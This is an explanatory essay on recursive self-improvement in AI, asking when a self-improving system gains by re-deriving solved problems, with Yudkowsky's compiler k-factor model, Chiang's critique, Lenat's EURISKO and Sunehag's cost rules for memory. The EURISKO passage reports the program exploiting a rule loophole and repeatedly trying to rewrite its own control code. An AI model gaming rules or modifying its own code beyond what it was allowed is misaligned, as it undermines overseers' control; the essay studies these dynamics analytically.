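# Would a self-improving AI solve the same problems again? Memory, repeated work and the speed of recursive self-improvement

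## What counts as self-improvement, and as solving a problem again?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps produce a better AI system, which then helps produce the next. Each system in the series is a generation. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and for decades it was mainly a topic in philosophy and speculative computer science. It is now a practical matter because AI companies use their current models to write code and run experiments for the models that will replace them.

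Suppose an AI designs a better memory system, installs it in itself and becomes more capable. The new version is probably better at designing memory systems than the old one was. Should it now design the memory system again? If it does, it may become an even better designer, and the same question would arise for memory and every other part it has improved. The AI could spend all its effort on problems it has already solved. Or each round could take less effort and bring a larger improvement than the last, in which case the AI would advance by repeating the work.

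The memory example dates from December 2008, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two requests to a very sophisticated AI in *Recursive Self-Improvement*. The first is to write a chess program. The AI uses what it knows to write the program and is unchanged afterwards. The second is to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories, where X happens to be the algorithm the AI itself uses. This is also a programming job, but the AI can put the result into its own code, and everything it does from then on, including its next programming job, will use the new algorithm.

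AI systems already design memory systems, though not yet quite in the form Yudkowsky described. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) describes an agent that searches through possible memory systems, each written as code. Its designs beat the best human-made ones in four domains that require long series of decisions. But the agent designs memory for other agents, so its success does not improve its own ability to search.

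### What an AI could change in itself

Most of these systems are language models, which produce text one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. A language model contains a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights store what the model has learned, and Zitong Yang (2026) assumes this in his definition of a continually self-improving AI.

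Training sets a model's weights, starting with pretraining. The network predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, which includes much of what people have ever written down. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. This takes a great deal of computing hardware. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

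Then the company freezes the weights and puts the model to use. The model can now draw only on its weights and on the text in its context window, which is limited in size. When a session ends, the text is gone and the weights are unchanged. Xiong and colleagues describe this statelessness as a bottleneck for agents that should learn from experience. Developers work around it with a scaffold, a program around the model that gives it tools, instructions, saved notes and checks on its output.

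"A better memory system" could mean several things, which take very different amounts of work. It could be a tidier file of notes with a better search function, which an agent can write in minutes and undo just as fast. It could be new knowledge in the weights, which takes further training and may disrupt other things stored there. Or it could be a new network design that makes better use of earlier text, which may require pretraining a new network that has to relearn most of what the old one had learned. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) also covers changes an AI might make to its hardware or its goals.

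The "self" in self-improvement is a fairly loose term. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) points out that if nearly all the source code changes from one generation to the next, it becomes unclear what has improved itself. The process could equally be described as a system building a different system that serves the same goals better. In a company, the system also includes people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work of making a leading model into engineering (code, infrastructure, oversight of training runs) and research (which experiments to run and what to make of the results). Claude, Anthropic's model, does a large share of the engineering, while people still choose most of the goals.

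### Good's argument, and what the term has come to mean

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The argument depends on iteration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a first AI that creates a second, which creates a third, with each better than the last at AI research and everything else.

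"Unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that builds a slightly better successor has shown that one step is possible. For the steps to continue at a good pace, extra intelligence has to bring enough extra design ability. The philosopher David Chalmers named this premise the proportionality thesis in 2010, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes it in a chronological survey of the field's vocabulary. The premise can fail, because improvements may get harder to find or some other input may run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of growth models to show that an explosion need not follow in those cases.

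Each machine in Good's sequence works on designing a better machine, a problem its predecessor has just solved. In that sense, an intelligence explosion would consist entirely of repeated work. The argument leaves open whether each machine inherits parts of the design unchanged, such as the memory or the learning method, or has to work them out again.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Yudkowsky popularised it from 2001 and may have coined it. He wanted it to cover an AI rewriting its own source code but not humans inventing farming. Others now use it more broadly. A 2026 note from METR, a research group that tests advanced AI models, lists Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines it about as broadly, as "when AI systems help train their successors".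 METR groups the forum LessWrong with Karpathy and Musk, which seems wrong, since LessWrong's own wiki entry requires an improvement in the ability to make self-improvements. The entry excludes human history because people hand down knowledge and infrastructure, but the brains that receive them stay the same.

Other writers include a growth rate in the definition. Yampolskiy requires the system to get "better at getting better", so engineering a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory chips would not. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), sets three conditions: the models keep producing further models, each generation brings bigger gains than the last, and friction does not cancel the effect. He thinks current AI development meets at most the first condition.

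Favaro and Clark instead reserve the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and they write that this has not happened. Yet a month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied it to AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic said it was already seeing. The same article reported Clark's forecast of a better than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" sense from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies merely become more productive at a compounding rate.

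A made-up case shows how much these usages differ. A company finishes its next model a month early because its current model wrote most of the code. By the loosest definition, this is recursive self-improvement. Lambert would ask whether the next model will save more than a month on the one after it. Favaro and Clark would not count the case, because people ran the project.

Cunningham and colleagues drop the term in their own analysis and ask when progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing hardware. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* keeps the term and uses it very broadly, to cover everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and from explosive growth to gains that soon stop. The broad usage is more convenient for a question about repeated work, because a team of engineers and models that retests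 last year's code is redoing solved work just as a lone AI would be. It also leaves open whether progress speeds up.

### Why solve a solved problem again?

A problem counts as solved once the system, or an earlier version of it, has produced an acceptable answer, which need not be the best one. Re-derivation means working out the answer again instead of retrieving it from storage. This takes work, meaning computation, which can be counted in steps, tokens or operations. A system might re-derive an answer for four reasons.

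An AI may have to solve a problem again because the old result is lost, as happens when a language model's session ends and its scaffold has saved nothing. A result can also survive in a form that no other system can use. Yudkowsky imagined two AIs running identical code that both see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, and neither can read the other's. In 2008, it was therefore easier to give a new AI program raw examples and let it repeat the learning than to import what another program had learned. Today's agents can at least leave each other notes in English, but the weights of one network still do not fit into a network of a different shape.

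A better solver may find a better answer to a problem that already has a good enough one. Anthropic gives each new Claude the same code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Reusing the 2025 answer instead of solving the problem again would have meant missing a further speedup of roughly 17 times.

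People have also benefited from redoing solved work. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026 better algorithms had made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as accurately as GPT-2 did. This gain is on one old target, and they add that a fuller measure would have to include what models can do with their training and how the savings in training time depend on a model's size.

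A change elsewhere may have broken the old answer. A household that has rewired its kitchen tests the smoke alarm again, although the alarm worked last week. General-purpose AI needs similar caution because, as Yampolskiy notes, an improvement in one area can come with a loss in another. The repeated work is mostly checking, and the problem needs solving again only if the check fails. Checking can still take a long time. Turchin gives the example of a chess program that its author expects to be 1% better than the previous version. Confirming this takes more than 10,000 games between the two, and a home computer needs about a day to play 10,000. Even then, a score of 5,050 to 4,950 would leave doubt, because if the two programs were equally good and never drew, the new one would still get at least that lead by luck about one time in six.

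Repetition can also be a form of training. A pianist still plays scales she learned in childhood because doing so improves her playing. The equivalent effect in a language model is a change in its weights, which happens only if a training program is running. A model with frozen weights can answer the same question a thousand times without getting better at it.

All four reasons apply both to tasks in the world and to steps in an AI's own design, but the benefits differ. A second, better chess program is useful only for chess, while a second, better memory system may improve everything the AI does later, including its third attempt at a memory system. Some changes to a system's own design help only once, however. Yudkowsky's example is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates source code into fast machine instructions. Compiling its own source code makes it faster, perhaps by 50%,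 but a second pass adds nothing because the faster compiler applies the same optimizations. A new memory system might also help only once if it just made recall quicker. It would do more if it helped the AI remember which designs had failed and why, since that would improve the search for the next one. A task can also change from one kind to the other. Anthropic's speed test is an exercise, but an engineer who used the same tricks in the company's real training code would make them a step in the design of the next Claude.

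How repeated work affects the speed of self-improvement depends on why the work is repeated. Redoing lost work only causes delay, and better records can prevent much of it. Returning to an old problem with a better solver is optional, so a sensible system would do it only when the likely gain outweighs the extra work. If the problem is part of the system's own design, the gain can carry over into later rounds of improvement. Checks after a change are much harder to skip, and Turchin expects their number to grow exponentially as the system becomes more complex. Practice takes work now but improves later performance if the system still has something to learn.

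Lambert expects the drag to keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential. He thinks that the more computing power and agents a company puts on a problem, "the more loss and repetition shows up", partly because similar models tend to come up with the same ideas. This is a practitioner's forecast, and he doesn't measure the repetition. It is also about duplicated effort, and has little bearing on a stronger model returning to an old problem and making the code 52 times as fast.

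## What does a second attempt at a solved problem gain?

A second attempt at a solved problem is wasted work unless something has changed since the first. The solver may have become better or faster, gained new information, or switched to a different method. The value of such a change is hard to measure in a large AI system but easy to work out for an optimizing compiler, as Yudkowsky did in November 2008. In 2021 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers to argue that an intelligence explosion will probably never happen.

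### A compiler that compiles itself

When an optimizing compiler recompiles its own source code, only the first pass normally makes it faster. The compiler can change how fast a program runs but must not change what it does, so its slow and fast versions have to produce the same output from the same input. The standard build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, still includes a second pass and compares its output with that of the first, because a difference would point to a bug.

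Yudkowsky saw a gap in this reasoning. A compiler might have too many possible speedups to try them all, so it would search for a fixed time and apply whatever it found. A faster compiler can search more in that time, so it can produce a better compiler than itself. Suppose the original compiler finds speedups worth 20%. The new one runs 1.2 times as fast, so it does 1.2 times as much searching. If twice the searching always finds twice the speedup, which Yudkowsky called unrealistic, the new compiler finds speedups worth 24%, and the one after that finds 24.8%.

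Write s(n) for the compiler's speed after n passes, with the original speed as s(0) = 1. Each pass goes back to the original source code, which on its own would give a speed of 1, and adds 0.2 for every unit of searching. The amount of searching is proportional to the current speed, so

s(n+1) = 1 + 0.2 s(n).

If the speed settles at some value s, another pass must leave it unchanged. Then s = 1 + 0.2s, so 0.8s = 1 and s = 1.25. The gap between the speed and this limit starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, because each pass removes four fifths of the remaining gap. However many times the compiler recompiles itself, it will never be more than 25% faster than it was at the start.

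The limit depends on the number 0.2. Yudkowsky called this quantity k, after the k of nuclear physics, which is the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. Here k is the size of each further gain relative to the gain that produced it. When k is below 1, the speed always levels off, approaching 1/(1 − k) times its original value. That is twice the original speed for k = 0.5, ten times for k = 0.9 and a hundred times for k = 0.99.

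At k = 1, each gain produces another of the same size, so the speed rises by the same amount every pass, without limit. Every pass takes the same time, so the growth does not accelerate. The gains get larger only when k is above 1.

| Passes | k = 0.2 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 | k = 0.2, with earlier speedups kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 3 | 3.64 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.248 | 4 | 5.37 | 1.73 |
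| 10 | 1.25 | 11 | 32.2 | 6.19 |

The last column keeps k at 0.2 but assumes that the compiler saves its discoveries and spends each pass on speedups it has not yet tried. Yudkowsky's compiler discards its discoveries and repeats its search on every pass, which is why its gain is capped at 25%. If it saved them, the second pass would add 24% of the original speed to the 20% gained on the first. The rule would become s(n+1) = 1.2 s(n), so the speed would grow by a fifth on every pass for as long as untried speedups lasted, and even this weak compiler would be about six times as fast after ten passes. Real compilers fall short of both columns because the best speedups tend to turn up early and the supply is limited.

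Gains also have to feed back into the process to count towards k. Yudkowsky gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and hoped that a team could use its tools to build better tools. A computer might have given such a team a 10% advantage on some problems, including computer design, but people still had to do most of the design work. The economist Robin Hanson objected that computers had raised office workers' productivity by far more than 10%. Yudkowsky replied that most office work doesn't produce better computers, so little of that gain, however large, fed back into improving them.

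Hanson thought feedback of this kind usually dies out quickly. In *Fund UberTool?*, an essay from the same debate, he discussed "storms" in which a set of tools improve one another, and wrote that no more than three in all of history have had enough effect to change the growth rate of the world economy. This is a good reason to doubt any particular proposal, but the few storms that did have that effect transformed the world. k can also change. The introductory website *intelligence explosion* describes a young AI whose self-improvement would stop almost at once if left alone. Its developers keep improving it until its own improvements are large enough to set off others. Yudkowsky later described the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking ability comes from using thinking ability to build better minds.

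### When the second attempt can come out differently

A compiler given the same source code and the same amount of time produces the same program again. Programmers can get a faster program from another pass by giving the compiler new information. In profile-guided optimization, they run the compiled program on typical data, record which parts run most often, and give the record to the compiler, which concentrates on optimizing those parts. The speedups are useful but modest.

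A language model can produce a different answer without new information because it usually picks its tokens partly at random. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m. In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind compares a system that succeeds on one attempt in ten with one that succeeds on four in ten. To have a 99% chance of a correct answer, the weaker system must be allowed 44 attempts and the stronger one 10.

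Those figures assume a check that always recognises a correct answer. With a poor check, another attempt can add nothing. Sunehag gives the example of a faulty line of code that should return the larger of two numbers, each either 0 or 1. A program generates a correct repair half the time. Otherwise it generates a repair that always returns the first number. A controller requests two repairs and returns the first to pass its tests. If it tests all four possible pairs of numbers, the chance of returning a correct repair rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If it tests only the pairs in which both numbers are equal, the wrong repair passes as well. The controller then always returns the first repair, and the chance stays at 1/2.

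Because a solved problem already has an acceptable answer, a system with a good check can compare a new answer with the old one and keep the better one. It then risks only the work spent on the second attempt. Anthropic's speed test allows this because timing the code shows which version is faster. It is much harder to tell whether a new memory system will help an AI do better research a year from now, and an AI with a misleading test for this could replace a good design with a worse one.

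### Chiang's argument

In "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (*The New Yorker*, March 2021), Chiang argued that a compiler can become more efficient by recompiling itself, but that an intelligence explosion also requires each version to be smarter, which recompiling doesn't achieve. He thought more speed wouldn't help much either. Running an AI with the ability of an average programmer a hundred times as fast for a year would be like locking an average person in a room for a century with one programming task, and he did not expect that person to produce a smarter AI. He thought that recursive self-improvement does occur, but in human civilization as a whole, where people build on each other's work.

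He was right that the compiler can only gain speed, because its job is fixed. But an AI designing its successor can also change what the new system computes, try a different learning method, or add abilities that the AI itself lacks. The compiler example shows that doing the same thing faster isn't enough for an intelligence explosion, but it leaves open whether an AI could find better things to do.

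*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang, accepts that compilers are a good analogy but objects to the size of his steps. Chiang asked how someone with an IQ of 300 could raise another person's from 300 to 350. The reply proposes going from 300 to 301 and repeating the process, since small improvements add up over many rounds. They do if each round gains about as much as the last (k = 1). But the time-limited compiler also makes small improvements, and a million of them total 25%. Breaking a leap into small steps therefore makes each step more plausible, but doesn't show that the improvements will continue.

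Another reply, *Until Its Time Comes*, agrees with Chiang that civilization is what improves itself, but disputes his picture of an AI working in isolation. Neural networks draw on data from people everywhere, and researchers and AI systems look for improvements together. This has become more true since 2021, as language models learn from a large part of everything people have written. An AI locked in Chiang's room would still have much of that writing to draw on. But if many of the gains come from outside the AI, it isn't improving itself on its own, and the pace will depend partly on how fast the outside world produces things worth learning.

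In *Self-improving AI* (2007), John Storrs Hall had also thought that the scientific community was the best example of learning without an evident upper limit, but he drew the opposite conclusion. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a scientific community of such machines. Hall also took speed more seriously than Chiang did. He calculated that, if computers kept improving at the same rate, in ten years a human-level AI would run a thousand times as fast as a person and could produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He left open the possibility that a fast AI of average ability would merely get a lot of work done, while one with the ability of an exceptional scientist would take off.

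Hall's answer works only if the machine community is at least somewhat like a human one. Scientists pursue different ideas because they differ in training, temperament and what they have read, but a million copies of one model may all pursue the same ones. Lambert observes that similar models tend to come up with the same ideas. This is a problem for Hall, because a community that keeps making the same attempt gains little from its size.

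### EURISKO

Unlike the compiler, a program called EURISKO could change what it did. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 as the successor to AM, a program that explored mathematics. AM began with basic ideas from set theory and a large collection of heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to investigate and which results are interesting. It rediscovered concepts such as the prime numbers, but then made fewer and fewer discoveries. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM's main limitation was its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

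The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as it did other fields. EURISKO's heuristics could propose new heuristics and could be applied to any rule in the system, including the rules for changing rules. For example, EURISKO started with the advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to them.

Rewriting heuristics turned out to be much harder than Lenat had expected, and *EURISKO* (1983) explains why. AM had invented concepts by making small changes to code in LISP, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. A small change to the code for a useful mathematical concept had a good chance of producing another useful one. Similar changes to the code for a heuristic almost always produced a useless rule, and often a harmful one. Lenat's solution was a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of labelled slots, such as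 the conditions in which it applied and the actions to take. Small changes now usually made sense. He later said that the project had produced nothing good in its first five years. EURISKO could rewrite its heuristics only because a person had spent years finding a form that made this possible.

EURISKO ran in three nested loops. It chose a topic, then a task within it, then a heuristic to apply to the task, and it reviewed the results afterwards. It also recorded how long each part of a rule took to run. Each rule was supposed to have a quick test for whether it might be relevant and a slower test for whether it really was. Many times, EURISKO found rules it had written whose quick test was the slower of the two, and corrected them. It could also reuse some of its past work, because each kind of slot had a setting for whether to store a value or recompute it. The better choice depends on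 how often the program needs the value and how often the value changes.

Lenat had also stored the three loops in an editable form so that EURISKO could improve its own control code, the most powerful kind of self-modification available to it. Every attempt led to bugs, which Lenat attributed to the program's inadequate grasp of programming and learning.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science fiction game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Its fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, lightly armoured and covered with small weapons, won the American championship in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules extensively, so EURISKO had to work out a solution again. It found that the new rules allowed players to destroy their own ships, which let it keep much the same strategy, and it won again in 1982.

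In one run, EURISKO gave Traveller a separate list of tasks. The list shrank as the program ran out of things to try, and days later EURISKO merged the remaining tasks into its general list for games. Because discoveries in a field often come in bursts, Lenat had designed the program to keep working on a topic through quiet periods, so it had not merged the lists too soon.

*Lenat's creativity* (1993) reports that Lenat concluded AM and EURISKO had ultimately failed as creative discovery systems. He believed they lacked common sense. In *When Will Machines Learn?* he called the absence of a large store of everyday knowledge the major bottleneck to automated knowledge acquisition. He had started a project called Cyc in 1984 to write that knowledge down by hand. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Its changes to itself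 were either blind or the product of simple rules, so they didn't lead to enough further changes (k was below 1, in the terms of the compiler example).

These explanations overlap, because common sense helps a searcher decide what to skip, but they suggest different remedies. Lenat's would be to add facts, while Yudkowsky's would be to build a program that searches better. Cyc was a long test of Lenat's remedy. It grew to contain millions of facts and rules but never became the machine that learns everything else for itself. That is evidence that adding facts is not enough, though hand-written facts may have been the wrong kind of knowledge.

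Hall argued that every new concept gives a program more things to combine, so its search gets larger with each success. Evolution has the same difficulty and, by this reasoning, should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, there must be some way to keep narrowing the search as the structure grows, and software might be able to use it. Hall was answering what other researchers called the bootstrap fallacy, the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit. He granted that half a century of failures supported the sceptics, but all of those failures involved systems with very limited abilities.

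Outsiders could not tell how much of EURISKO's success was Lenat's own, because he helped the program by pruning its heuristics and kept the source code private. A 2009 forum post, *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, complained that nobody seemed to have confirmed the results or even seriously tried. After Lenat died in 2023, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the code had turned up in a Stanford archive, and another enthusiast has since got it running with almost no changes. The failure is easier to believe than the successes, because Lenat reported it even though he had the most to gain from denying it.

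EURISKO is a weak guide to current AI, because language models have much of the everyday knowledge that Lenat found it lacked, and they write far better programs than it did. Modern agents that edit their own code are a more relevant test.

### What counts as recursive gain

The compiler and EURISKO both improved themselves, and both stopped. To tell one-off improvement from the kind that continues, Sunehag defines recursive gain as a comparison between a system and the successor it helps produce. Both systems get the same task, which is to make an improvement of a certain size, and the same limit on outside information. The gain is positive if the successor needs less work than its producer, or if it can make a larger improvement within the same amount of work. With w(r, q) as the least work that system r needs for an improvement of size q, the first of these conditions is

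w(successor, q) < w(producer, q).

Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement is that one condition or the other holds repeatedly along a line of systems, each of which helps to produce the next. A system counts as helping only if changing some part of it would change how the next one comes about. Merely copying a part across doesn't count.

The size of an improvement is relative to the system making it. Suppose an AI scores 50 on some test and needs 100 hours to build a successor that scores 60. If the successor can then build one that scores 70 in 80 hours, and ten points are equally valuable at both levels, the recursive gain is positive. If the successor can only build another system that scores 60, but takes just one hour to do it, its speed on the solved problem is no evidence about how it would do on the next one. Anthropic's speed test resembles the second case. Every Claude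 starts from the same code, so the results show how much better later models are at that exercise, but not whether each Claude makes the next one easier to improve.

The compiler fails by this standard. With a fixed search, the second pass improves nothing. With a time-limited search, the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, the second makes the result only about 3% faster, and no later pass comes near 20%.

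Sunehag also constructs a small program that passes. It searches an unsorted catalogue for particular words written in 0s and 1s. As it searches, it divides the entries by whether they have a 0 or a 1 in a given position, and it keeps both groups so that a later search can start from one that an earlier search set aside. Over a limited series of requests, each round takes less work than the one before, even after counting the work of writing down the new state. Undoing the first division in a round removes the saving from the next round. The gain comes entirely from keeping the results of earlier work. Sunehag's more general results on stored information concern when remembering takes less work than recomputing.

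Gains of this sort cannot go on forever at the same task. Suppose an improvement of a given size takes w steps at first. Each reduction saves at least one step, and a successful run takes at least one, so there can be at most w − 1 reductions in a row. If the first improvement takes 5 steps, later ones can take 4, 3, 2 and 1, which makes four reductions. To continue after that, the system has to attempt improvements of a different size, use a different amount of outside information, or achieve more with the same work.

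For a real AI project, the bound of w − 1 is far too large to matter. An improvement that takes 10^20 operations could in principle be shortened by one operation almost 10^20 times. The same reasoning gives a tighter limit when each saving is large. If every generation halved the work, 10^20 operations would shrink to about one after 66 generations. All those improvements together would take less than twice the work of the first, so a system with such strong recursive gain would use up the possible savings very quickly. It would also have improved 66 times by then, so the bound is no reason to expect an early stall. It does mean that an AI can't keep progressing forever just by reducing the work needed for the same step.

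Progress does not have to slow down when recursive gain is missing. Sunehag points out that each improvement can take more work than the last and still arrive sooner, if there is more computing power or if more people and agents work in parallel. He also counts human and machine work separately. Suppose one model takes 1,000 hours of researchers' time, and the next takes 500 hours but three times as much computation. If researchers are the bottleneck, the second model will be ready sooner despite the extra computation.

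### Going back over a finished proof

In September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 AI agents work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 88 hours, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. They proved that in three dimensions, with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, a solution can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that some quantity in it grows without limit.

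That settled the question, and people went back to the proof immediately. According to Sunehag, a paper posted the next day used a language model to inspect the version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and built on it to prove a further result. Another study explained part of the construction more simply and gave a clearer model of its core. Going over the proof again helped people do further work, though it didn't make the theorem any more certain.

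Sunehag uses the word "grind" for success through a great deal of work and "grasp" for the ability to get the same result with less. He says a new explanation of an old proof improves human grasp if it gives readers ideas or methods that save them work on related problems. Days earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that the main value of solving such problems is the understanding it brings. He thought a solution from an autonomous system whose workings stay hidden would add almost nothing to mathematics. The follow-up papers soon recovered some of that value, though it is too early to say how much work they will save.

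The agents were no better at finding proofs after a mathematician had explained theirs, so this second look at solved work was worthwhile, but it wasn't self-improvement. It could contribute to self-improvement if a company trained a later model on the clearer explanation, or gave it to agents as a reference, and the resulting system was better at building AI.

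## When is it cheaper to remember a solution than to work it out again?

Saving a solution pays off only if finding and using it later takes less work than solving the problem again. Sunehag uses the term "work-reducing information" for stored results or methods that lower the work a later task needs. To find out whether an item qualifies, he compares two copies of a system that differ only in whether they have it. Both copies get the same task, the same standard of success and the same limit on outside help. If the least work they need is w(with) and w(without), the item saves

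Δ = w(without) − w(with),

and it counts as work-reducing information if Δ is positive. The limit on outside help matters because a hint can make a memory redundant. A chess program's book of openings saves it nothing if someone is already telling it the best move.

The stored item can be a result. Language models usually keep the results of their calculations on earlier text so they don't have to repeat them for later tokens. Suppose a program asks a model for 44 separate answers to one long question. If the model would otherwise process the question again before each answer, keeping those results lets it process the question once instead of 44 times.

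A remembered solution can also be a method. Sunehag's example is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if it matches. A program could work out what one cell will hold after 1,024 steps by simulating every step, which takes 524,800 updates of single cells. But whenever the number of steps is a power of two, as 1,024 is, the answer depends on the starting values of only two cells, which here are the cell itself and the one 1,024 places to its right. A short program can move along the row from one to the other, in about a thousand moves, and compare them. This program contains no past results, and it stays the same length however long the row is. Finding the shortcut may take far more work than using it.

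### A hundred related tasks

The savings can mount up quickly when each task builds on the last. Suppose a system receives a string of 0s and 1s that grows by one digit at a time, and after each new digit it must report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. If it starts afresh, it has to read the whole string every time, and Sunehag counts n + 1 units of work for the nth task. If it has kept its last answer and its place in the string, it only has to read the new digit and update the answer, which takes 2 units. Over N tasks, the totals are

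2N with the last answer kept, and
2 + 3 + … + (N + 1) = N(N + 3)/2 without it.

For N = 100 tasks, the system that remembers its solutions does 200 units of work, while the system that starts afresh does 5,150, about 26 times as much. For 1,000 tasks, the totals are 2,000 and 501,500, so starting afresh takes about 250 times as much work.

Keeping old results is useful because it stops this system from slowing down as its tasks get longer, but it does not produce recursive gain. The hundredth task takes 2 units, the same as the first. The work per task would fall only if the saving grew by more from one task to the next than the work of starting afresh, and here both grow by exactly 1.

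### When to keep a result, and when to let it go

The system in this example stores one answer and one position, which costs next to nothing. A large index or a library of tested programs takes work to build, needs upkeep and occupies storage. Let H be the number of tasks still to come, Δ the work the resource saves on each of them, κ its upkeep and storage per task, and C the cost of building it, all converted to the same units. By Sunehag's rule, building and keeping the resource is cheaper than doing without it when

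H(Δ − κ) > C.

Suppose an index takes 400 units to build, saves 10 units per task and needs 2 units of upkeep per task. The net saving is 8 units per task, so the index makes up for the 400 units after 50 tasks. A system with only 30 tasks left should not build it. But if the index already exists, discarding it would not recover the 400 units, so the system should keep it as long as it saves more per task than its upkeep uses.

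A resource that was worth building can stop being worth keeping. Sunehag considers one that saves a unit of work on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing on the tasks in between. After 1,000 tasks it has saved 10 units. If upkeep takes a hundredth of a unit per task, it has also used 10 units, so the resource has just broken even. After 10,000 tasks it has saved 14 units and used 100. Any upkeep per task, however small, eventually adds up to more than savings that become rare this fast. An AI with a long history will have many results like this, and it should delete them.

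Sunehag's other rule applies to a resource that may be lost, such as a file that another program might overwrite. Let m be the maintenance per task that would prevent a loss, π the chance of a loss on each task if there is no maintenance, and R the work of recovering the resource afterwards. Maintenance is cheaper on average when

m < πR.

If rebuilding a lost resource takes 1,000 units of work and the chance of losing it is 1% per task, skipping maintenance adds an average of 10 units per task. Maintenance that takes 5 units per task is then worthwhile. If a backup can be restored with only 50 units, skipping maintenance adds an average of half a unit per task, and the same maintenance is wasteful. A system could also do without the lost resource if the extra work on later tasks is less than the work of maintaining or rebuilding it.

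Recovery may mean working the result out again, which a better problem solver can do with less work. Suppose the next generation can rebuild the 1,000-unit resource with 100 units of work. Without maintenance, it would do an average of 1 unit of rebuilding work per task, so it should drop the 5 units of maintenance per task that were right for its predecessor. Over 200 tasks, the old system does 1,000 units of maintenance and never has to rebuild anything. The new one loses the resource about twice and does about 200 units of work to rebuild it. A log of their activity would show the new system solving the same problem repeatedly, even though it does a fifth as much work to keep the resource available.

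The keep-or-rebuild rule supports the same conclusion. When a system gets better at solving a problem from scratch, w(without) falls, and the saving Δ shrinks unless using the stored answer also takes less work. Many stored answers will then no longer be worth maintaining. So frequent re-derivation need not mean that self-improvement is stalling. The share of a system's work spent on re-derivation is a better guide to that than the number of re-derivations, because a system that has made no progress and keeps poor records will also re-derive answers often.

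However, greater skill makes a lost result easier to recover only if finding it required skill. If an AI loses the outcome of a month-long experiment, a more capable successor may still need a month to repeat the experiment. Time limits can also make storage necessary. Sunehag constructs a table of T yes-or-no answers that a short program can generate in full. If a system must answer each question within a certain time, always starting from the same saved state, that state must contain at least about T/2 bits. The system cannot rely on the short program instead, because the program would take too long to run.

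### Memories that cost more than they save

In the 1980s, researchers who built programs that learned from their own problem solving found that searching for a relevant memory could take longer than the work the memory was meant to save.

One of these programs, PRODIGY, planned sequences of actions, such as how to stack blocks in a given order. It used explanation-based learning: it worked out why a single attempt had succeeded or failed, then turned the reason into a general rule about which options to try or avoid. At each decision, it had to test whether a rule applied, and the test took work even when the rule did not apply. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) concluded in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* that applying a rule must save more work in total than testing for it takes. Minton (1988) reported in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based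 Learning* that, for this reason, the knowledge such systems learned might not be useful in practice. According to *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, he found that solving problems could take more work after learning than before. Researchers call this the utility problem.

Even a correct rule can slow a system down if checking whether it applies takes too many steps. Suppose a rule applies to one decision in 100 and saves 500 steps when it does, an average of 5 steps per decision. The rule is worth keeping if the check takes 2 steps, but if the check takes 10, the rule adds a net 5 steps per decision.

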